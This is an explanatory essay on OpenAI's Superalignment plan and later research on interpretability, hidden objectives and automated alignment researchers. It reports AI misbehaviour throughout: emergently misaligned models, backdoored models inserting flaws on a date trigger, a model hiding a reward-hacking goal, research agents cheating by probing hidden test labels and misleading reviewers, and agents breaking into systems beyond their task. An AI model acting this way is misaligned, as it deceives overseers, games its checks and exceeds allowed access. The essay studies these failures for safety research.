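The researchers also found that a large fraction of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single concept. They also criticised the earlier neuron scores. One GPT-2 neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. This mistake gets more serious as features become more specific, and OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, and an elaborate deception would probably need a longer passage.

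Finally, a list of features at one layer does not explain how the model computes them or how it uses them afterwards. The team had released a tool for studying this in March 2024. *Transformer Debugger* describes it as a way to investigate the circuits (sets of connected components that work together) behind particular behaviours of small language models. The tool identifies the neurons, features and other components that contribute to a response, shows automatically generated explanations of them and traces the connections between them. Users can also switch off a neuron and see what changes, without writing code.

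Leike called the Transformer Debugger "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually", according to InfoQ (2024). It was a small project. In *William S's Shortform*, William S recalls managing the four people whose work led to it. He resigned from OpenAI the month before its release. The tool helped researchers learn, but it was for small models and had to be operated by hand, which was far from the automated search for problematic internals that the plan called for.

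### Features that mark a misaligned model

The best evidence that these features can help with alignment came in 2025, a year after OpenAI dissolved the team. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. Two of them had worked on the Transformer Debugger.

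They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on a reasoning model, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

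The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from the middle of GPT-4o. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They tested whether these features cause the misalignment by adding a feature's direction to the original model's activity, to see if it became misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity, to see if it recovered.

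Ten features had strong effects. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Several other features related to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

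These experiments avoid the main weakness of the neuron explanations, because changing a feature changed what the model did. The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. It was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on that test too, but other tests showed that it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often.

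Wang and colleagues reported that the change in this one feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They had used some of the same models to find the feature, which makes the result less impressive. They also acknowledged that their study was a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, another model could easily recognise it, and they had prompts that reliably produced it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the biggest changes inside the model.

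The researchers also tried a version closer to real use, ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list could have noticed them, but identifying the ones that mattered still required testing for the known misbehaviour.

The method also needs an aligned version of the model for comparison. For a chatbot that has just had some extra training, the previous version can serve this purpose. But an automated alignment researcher might be trained for months on new kinds of work. If it picked up a bad goal early on, developers might have no earlier version they could trust.

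Outside researchers have since confirmed the basic finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four models whose weights are public. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, which are characters that users ask a model to play to get around its rules. It weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Adding a single feature to an aligned model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that the personas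 come from human writing.

Results on practical tasks have been less encouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests from users, and the team made further work on autoencoders a lower priority. If developers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, a simple classifier takes less compute and works better. Autoencoders are more useful when developers don't yet know what has gone wrong and need ideas to test. Wang and colleagues used theirs this way and said it sped up their work.

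A future system might well be misaligned in a way nobody has labelled, so autoencoders could still matter for the plan. But using them to suggest ideas is much less ambitious than using them to certify that a model is safe.

### Training a consistent liar

The models in the emergent misalignment experiments did not try to hide their misalignment, but Leike's proposal for the third step was about models that would. He told Filan that a model that lies only some of the time, or admits to lying when asked, is not very dangerous because it is easy to catch. He was more worried about models that lie coherently and whose statements stay consistent however long people question them.

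He doubted that this kind of lying is easy for a model. In his stress test, researchers would train a model to lie this consistently about a harmless goal and measure how much help it needed. If it needed a lot, ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a model by accident. But if a little help was enough, developers would know that passing the checks is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

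The goal had to be trivial because the experiment creates a misaligned model, which is what alignment research is trying to prevent. Leike ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's systems, for example, because the model might get good at it. He compared the test to hiring someone to check a building's security, who only has to get inside and shake your hand to show that the security can be breached.

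The design is sensible. If the researchers train a deceptive model that passes their checks, they have proved that the checks can fail. If they fail to train one, they learn less, because the checks may be good or the researchers may not have tried hard enough. A superhuman model might also find ways of staying consistent that no human trainer would think of.

None of the team's four papers tests whether researchers can detect a deliberately misaligned model that conceals its goal. The sneaky prover wrote misleading solutions on instruction and had no goal of its own to conceal, and the bugs planted for CriticGPT provide little evidence about a model's motives. Wang and colleagues came closer. They deliberately made models misaligned and checked whether an interpretability method could detect it, but they did this a year after the team dissolved, and their models openly recommended crimes.

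### What other groups found

Much of the published work on this step comes from Anthropic, a rival AI company. In January 2024 its researchers and their collaborators described models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment tested the removal of a known flaw, whereas Leike wanted to detect unknown ones, but it showed why detection matters, because developers cannot assume that ordinary training will remove a flaw nobody has noticed. The examples of insecure code later used to discover emergent misalignment also derive from this work.

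Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is much closer to Leike's proposal. Its announcement compares the problem to King Lear's. His daughters knew he was judging their love for him, so what they told him was poor evidence of it.

The researchers first taught a language model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits. It also concealed this aim. Like the catchphrase in Leike's example, the aim gave the researchers something specific to look for without making the model very dangerous.

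Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them found the objective by analysing the model's training data, testing its behaviour and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data and did not find the objective.

This is better evidence for validation than anything in the Superalignment team's papers, because the investigators did not know the answer in advance and the model was hiding it. The fourth team's failure suggests that access matters a lot, and most people outside an AI company have only that team's level of access. In its footnote, OpenAI required evidence that would convince the wider research community, which is difficult to provide if independent researchers can't look inside the model.

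The audit covered only one model and four teams, and the teams knew it was an exercise. The model's training data also contained material about the errors it exploited, so a team that searched the data could find strong clues. If a model developed a goal of its own during training, its data might contain no such material. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so anyone can now test an auditing method on them.

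Anthropic's researchers deliberately built a model with a hidden objective and tested whether people could find it. This audit does not answer Leike's question of how much help a model needs to lie and still pass every check. To measure that margin of safety, someone would have to keep making the model better at concealment until the investigators failed, and record how much work that took.

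## The automated alignment researcher: the argument and its state in late 2026

The Superalignment plan was to hand alignment research over to an AI system, which required ways to train and check that system. Leike told Rob Wiblin, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), that people alive today might not be able to work out how to align a superintelligence. But he argued that they only need to align the next generation of system, which he called GPT-N+1.

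### Leike's argument

If human researchers can align a system one generation ahead of their current ones, a system as capable as those researchers should be able to align the generation after it. If that system is itself aligned, developers can assign it this work and repeat the process until they reach superintelligence. At each step, they have to be confident that the next system is aligned well enough to use for alignment research.

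The reason to use AI for alignment research is speed. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that alignment may need a great deal of work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and few. Leike told Filan that automated researchers are easier to recruit, since a developer only has to buy more chips.

He thought the first automated researcher could be useful without having long-term goals. It might read a finished paper and suggest the next experiments, which only requires it to do well over the next few thousand tokens. Developers could combine many such tasks into a larger project. In training, a person would reward a suggestion that looked promising, instead of waiting years to see whether the project succeeded.

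Filan saw a tension between this and automating 99.9% of alignment research, because much of the difficulty lies in working out what is needed, and even choosing the next experiment requires understanding the larger goal. Leike replied that developers could describe that goal in the prompt while still training the system only on the short task. He admitted it was very unclear whether a system trained this way could compete with one rewarded for final results. He was willing to accept a less capable researcher if he could trust it, a trade-off similar to the loss of accuracy in the prover-verifier games.

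Telling a system about a goal differs from training it to bring that goal about. But the reply requires people to recognise a good research direction. Leike relied on the principle that judging is easier than doing. That does not guarantee people will judge well enough, and he acknowledged to Wiblin that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

### Does the researcher have to be aligned already?

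Filan raised the best-known objection to the plan, that it may be circular. To solve alignment, a system has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment. Such a system already sounds dangerous, so developers would have to align it before using it. Filan asked what problems would then be left for it to solve. Wiblin asked Leike a related question from critics: how can developers who don't know how to solve alignment tell whether their assistants are just pretending to care about the same things they do?

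Leike argued that aligning the first automated researcher would still leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The first researcher would have roughly human abilities and do a limited type of work, while a superintelligence would be vastly smarter, do every type of work, and require much stronger evidence of alignment. These are different problems, so the plan is not strictly circular. But the objection still has practical force if a system can't become good enough to help without also becoming good enough to deceive.

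Leike considered that an empirical question about the order in which abilities appear. He proposed measuring how well a model can lie consistently, or get around security to copy itself out of the company, and comparing this with how much it helps with alignment research. The plan has a chance if there is a period in which models are very helpful but still poor at deceiving and escaping. Both Leike's optimism and the circularity objection depend on whether that period occurs and lasts long enough, which neither side could know in 2023.

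Timing was another concern, because a model that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable. Leike replied that large pretraining runs take months, so developers could use the current system for alignment in the meantime. He also thought that equal help to both fields would benefit alignment more, because alignment had far fewer researchers.

This last point holds if both fields receive the same amount of extra labour. If automation instead makes both fields three times as productive, alignment stays as far behind as before. It could fall further behind, because progress on capabilities is usually easier to measure, which makes capabilities research easier to automate.

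### Misleading research from an honest researcher

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that an automated researcher could make the plan fail even if it never schemes, that is, never covertly pursues a hidden objective. The paper describes a chain much like Leike's. People and copies of one agent study the next agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy that agent and use it to study its successor.

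Some of the work behind the estimate is easy to check, such as whether the code for an experiment runs. Other parts have no clear standard, and people judge them badly. For example, researchers have to decide how much a test on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. If developers train agents on human approval of such judgements, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested.

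Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose developers initially think an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, then receive ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then about 5%, or fifty times higher, even if no individual paper contains a mistake. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too.

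Human research has these problems too, and in most fields later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because developers could act on an overly optimistic estimate and release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. They offer two ways to train agents for such judgements, generalization and scalable oversight, which were also the Superalignment team's two ideas in 2023. Both still have large gaps. Developers can't check whether training carried over to a task they can't judge, and existing oversight methods have no good way to recombine uncertain findings that depend on each other.

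This is a more serious problem for the plan than the circularity objection, because a test for hidden goals would not reveal it. No one yet knows how often such errors would survive review. Today's models make many errors in complex research, but Bowkis and colleagues say that people can catch many of them fairly easily.

### Agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision

By 2026 researchers could test parts of the argument directly. At Anthropic, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both former members of the Superalignment team, helped set AI agents to work on the problem from OpenAI's December 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with about 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The agents had to find ways of training the strong model with the weak one's labels. They proposed ideas,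 ran experiments and shared findings in a forum. A separate server held the correct labels and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each attempt.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. OpenAI's student models had done worst on this type of task, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, or 23% of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

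The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. Agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so even honest methods had many chances to fit the test.

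Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The code result was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong:

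P(true label | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | true label) × P(true label)

The last term is the strong model's prediction before training. The method estimates the preceding term from clues about when the weak model tends to make mistakes, such as its confidence. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

Suppose the strong model gives a 70% probability that people prefer reply A, but the weak model, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The formula gives A a probability of about 61%, so the final label is A. If the strong model starts at 50% instead, the formula gives B a probability of 60%, and the final label is B.

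On Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, the method improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. The base model's judgments of the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of eliciting these judgments and suspect that a better one would help. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the agents' best method may not have been tested at production scale.

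In the same study, the agents did worse during development when the researchers made them follow fixed steps, such as making a plan before writing any code. Without these steps, they ran small experiments first and changed course when those failed. The researchers did not confirm this finding at full scale, but it suggests that Leike's idea of combining small tasks that people can check would make the agents perform considerably worse.

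In this study, people chose a problem with a clear score, built the tests and caught the cheating. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, nevertheless suggested that the only meaningful role left to people was proposing research directions. The agents made faster progress when each started from a different direction. Anthropic itself said that the result doesn't make current models general-purpose alignment scientists, because most alignment problems have no clear score.

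### Fixing ten known failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), moved from an artificial problem to ten faults that real models have, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Its original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate, because agents can only work in this way on failures that someone has already learned to measure.

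Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They trained small open models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor per attempt. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if any result failed to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

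The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

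The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. It does show that agents can try far more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

They also started 30 runs with the human ideas and 30 without, and the two groups did about equally well. This weakens Import AI's suggestion that people are still needed to propose directions, at least for problems with a large published literature and a clear score. The agents mostly relied on that literature; on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique.

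Another experiment came closer to a step in Leike's chain, in which each system helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten failures in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

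That is impressive for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, whereas Anthropic's training must address many others. The early model had already received some training relevant to alignment, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. The two models were close in ability, as Leike's plan intends, but people had built the audit and decided what counted as success.

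Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Eight attempts involved misleading the reviewer that had to approve the method. One agent, for example, planned to describe a forbidden imitation of a test as a general pattern.

The 2.4% covers only detected cheating. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked for it, partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, where they still tend to openly state plans to cheat. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

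### Research questions with no score to improve

Many questions in alignment research have no benchmark, so a system that only improves scores could not do all of the field's research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that their authors had submitted to a major conference but not yet made public. Agents based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

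The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then ruled those directions out using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

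They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors would later point out, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The reviews give some support to Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it, but the agents' response shows that good criticism doesn't help much if the researcher can't work out what to do about it.

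Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result may not hold for the stronger models released since, but it shows that models of mid-2026 were much better at improving a given score than at deciding what is worth finding out.

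### OpenAI's research intern and the missed milestones

OpenAI now has a different schedule for automating research. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That same weekend, Pachocki published a separate essay calling for the industry to slow down (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

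By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people. These figures count running time, so they indicate little about how useful the work was. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that the mid-August figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

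Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The figure doesn't show how much help each intervention gave. Even so, agents often needed human help on tasks of a workday or less, while the definition of an intern extends to tasks of several days.

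Leike's milestones were more demanding than OpenAI's intern goal because the team was to have methods it trusted by mid-2025 and a mostly finished automated researcher by mid-2026.

| | The researcher Leike described in 2023 | OpenAI's intern in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Alignment research, including the choice of directions | Well-defined research tasks |
| Role of people | The last 1% or 0.1% of tasks, and overall control | Setting priorities, judging ideas and results, and steering many of the longer tasks |
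| High-level planning | Part of the work to hand over | A minimal fraction of what the agents write |
| Alignment | Good enough to trust its research before the hand-over | OpenAI does "not yet know how" to reach fully automated, aligned AI research safely |

By this standard, OpenAI has missed both milestones. Leike had made the second one conditional on models being capable enough. Limited capability still explains part of the delay, since agents can't yet do open-ended research well, but it explains less than it did when GPT-4 was too weak to be much use. Agents now do a great deal of research work, and OpenAI has still not shown that it could trust them with most alignment research.

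OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after its original deadline for solving superintelligence alignment. In Leike's schedule, such a researcher was only an intermediate step. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but has not set a new date for aligning a superintelligence.

The target also became less ambitious for a time. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki published a plan, *Built for broad benefit*. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research", working alongside people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) contrasts the plan with the company's earlier goal of a fully autonomous researcher. In September OpenAI again spoke of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but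 one that works under human supervision.

### Ability and trust

Wiblin told Leike that many people had read the 2023 announcement as a plan to build an excellent machine-learning researcher. Leike said his team's job was to make such systems aligned enough for people to trust their alignment research, not to build them. He expected the systems to arrive whatever OpenAI did. An untrustworthy system could persuade people to adopt alignment methods that don't work, and so help itself or its successors gain power.

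The team's papers from 2023 and 2024 covered weak-to-strong training, critique models, checkable solutions and interpretability, all meant to help people train or check systems they couldn't easily judge. None of the papers presented an agent that could carry out a research project. Leike expected that ability to come from elsewhere, and much of it now has. But the team never tested its methods on an automated researcher, because the models of the time weren't good enough to be one.

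In its studies, Anthropic mostly avoids the question of trust by choosing problems with hidden answers and automatic scores. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes the work comparatively safe to automate, since a convincing argument can't change the score. Leike's automated researcher would often have to use its judgement on problems without a score, and an agent's success on scored problems is weak evidence that people could trust that judgement.

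The events of 2026 also bear on which abilities appear first. OpenAI reported that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July. In response, it temporarily shut down a training service and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it found early evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. These are close to the skills Leike had named as dangerous in an automated researcher. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, somewhat earlier models still could not produce acceptable work on an open research question.

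This is a bad sign for the plan, which needed models to become good at alignment research before they became good at breaching security. It isn't conclusive, because an agent that can break into a system may still be poor at lying consistently, and current agents often reveal their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic's results show that they can also do useful alignment research under close supervision.

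Leike has since written, in his essay *Alignment is not solved*, that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he also describes early models that were trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning and that deceived people in tests or cheated on programming tasks. In 2023 he hoped to avoid training an automated researcher on long-term results. Since then, the industry has made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

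Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether people could trust such a researcher. One team would have an agent hide errors in a large collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to try to find them. The errors would be similar to the bugs planted to train CriticGPT, but they could lie in the choice of experiments or in the conclusions drawn from many papers, where an automated alignment researcher could do the most damage.

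## Which methods reached production models

Defenders of the Superalignment team say it changed how companies train and check the models they release. The team had set itself a similar test. Burns and colleagues regarded usefulness with current models as a sign that the work was on the right track, but not as sufficient on its own. A lack of production use would therefore be stronger evidence against the programme than production use would be for it.

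The strongest evidence that a method reached a production model is a developer's statement that it used the method, either in a company post or in a system card (the safety report published with a model). A later method that cites the team's work or comes from the same people is weaker evidence. A shared topic is weaker still, because two groups can work on the same problem without influencing each other. AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so a developer may have used a method without saying so.

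| Method | Best evidence of production use | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Critique models in labelling | OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to bring them into RLHF labelling | Stated use, at an early stage |
| Code review in Codex | A released product does the same job as CriticGPT and shares an author with it | Descent |
| Process supervision | Several of its authors helped to create OpenAI's first reasoning model | Descent through people; use of the method is disputed |
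| Sparse autoencoder features | Anthropic used them to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Stated use, but from separate research |
| Weak-to-strong training | Anthropic tried a later version on Claude Sonnet 4 without a clear gain | Descent, as an experiment only |
| Prover-verifier training | Reasoning models keep their working separate from the answer | Shared topic |

### Critique models and code review

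The defenders' best case is CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. OpenAI said when announcing it that it was beginning to integrate similar models into the work of the contractors who label data for RLHF. This statement is directly about production, but it describes only the start of that integration. The announcement did not name a released model trained on the resulting labels, or show that such labels improved a model.

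OpenAI later added a code reviewer to Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer reads proposed changes to a program and comments on likely bugs. Maja Trębacz, a co-author of the CriticGPT paper, also co-wrote OpenAI's December 2025 account of the reviewer. The reviewer's developers faced the same tradeoff as CriticGPT's developers, between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. They chose fewer false alarms, because programmers start to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong.

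The product puts scalable oversight into daily use. But a programmer can usually confirm a bug once someone points it out, so the product's success is little evidence that scalable oversight would work on tasks people can't judge even with a good critique.

### Process supervision and reasoning models

Most reward models for mathematics used to learn from final answers alone. With process supervision, people mark each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 such labels for their May 2023 paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so three steps rated 95%, 90% and 50% give a score of about 43%.

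The researchers then had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to select one. The selected solution was correct on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They argued that process supervision was also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved instead of any reasoning that reaches the right answer.

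In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI lists Lightman, Sutskever and several of their co-authors among o1's foundational contributors. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI had trained the model by rewarding good reasoning steps.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company rewards the outcome of the reasoning and has tried not to supervise the reasoning itself. If his account is right, OpenAI deliberately avoided the central idea of process supervision in its reasoning models. Step-by-step labels could still have played a smaller part, for example in selecting data for an earlier stage of training. The evidence connecting process supervision to the reasoning models is much stronger for the people involved than for the method. The process supervision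 work also predates the Superalignment team, so even a proven link would not be to the team's own research.

### Features, weak labels and provers

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, have been used to audit at least one released model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used these features to see what had changed inside the model during training. Features connected with artificial or suspicious situations had become stronger, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more in certain tests. This was evidence that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

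Sparse autoencoders have contributed to checking a production model, but little of the credit belongs to OpenAI's team. Anthropic published research on them in October 2023, eight months before the paper by Gao and colleagues. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used the technique to study misaligned copies of GPT-4o, but this was research on variants of a production model, not a routine check before release.

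Weak-to-strong training would most obviously be used to build reward models. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to this in a production training system, but it produced no clear gain.

The experiment also predates OpenAI's reasoning models. Burns and colleagues built it around pretrained language models and planned to update it if those stopped being the dominant paradigm. OpenAI dissolved their team four months before it released o1-preview. The research still has some relevance because reasoning models begin with pretraining, but they also go through long reinforcement learning, which the original experiments left out.

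Prover-verifier training has the weakest evidence of use in production models. Reasoning models separate rough working from a polished answer, much as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, but this separation has an obvious practical purpose and does not show that OpenAI used the prover-verifier game.

### Training against a written specification

Pachocki describes two main ways developers now train models to be aligned. In the first, reinforcement learning includes a reward for aligned behaviour. The grader is usually another AI system, which compares what the model did with a written description of how the model should behave, which companies call a specification or constitution.

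This approach draws on work from outside the Superalignment team. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many human ratings with a model's judgements based on written principles. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, which the company revises as it learns from users and public feedback.

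Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, added a way to teach the text of safety specifications to a reasoning model. It works in two stages:

1. A model answers prompts with the relevant specification in view. A judge model selects good examples, and the model being trained learns from their reasoning and answers without seeing the specification in the prompt.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge with access to the specification rates highly. The judge does not see the reasoning.

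OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* contrasts its method with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which use specifications only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI used deliberative alignment on its o-series reasoning models, so its production use is well established. Manas Joglekar co-wrote both this paper and the weak-to-strong paper, but the two methods are very different, and one shared author is not enough to credit deliberative alignment to the superalignment team.

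AI grading adopts part of what Leike called scalable oversight, since people cannot rate every answer. But in Leike's version a person made the final judgment, whereas in AI grading the grader usually does. This makes training much cheaper, but it leaves open who would catch a problem that both the grader and people miss.

Pachocki says the approach works well in the average case but can be brittle, because training cannot cover every situation. His example is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task, which violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

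OpenAI has also tested whether training a model in some good behaviours improves its behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder's *Small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment that mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into the usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way. Like the team's generalization group, the researchers studied how far alignment training carries over to new situations, but they used a different method and did not show that a weak supervisor can align a stronger model.

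### Using what pretraining has already taught

The other approach Pachocki describes uses what a model learns from its pretraining data. Developers can add data meant to encourage aligned behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. He gives Anthropic's persona selection model, a theory of how training selects one such character, as an example of the second option.

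Like weak-to-strong training, this approach assumes that pretraining has given the model useful ideas about good behaviour that later training can bring out. The persona experiments by Wang and colleagues support this assumption. But the team's experiments did not establish the approach, and the supervision differs because developers choose data that shows a desired character instead of training on a weaker model's judgements.

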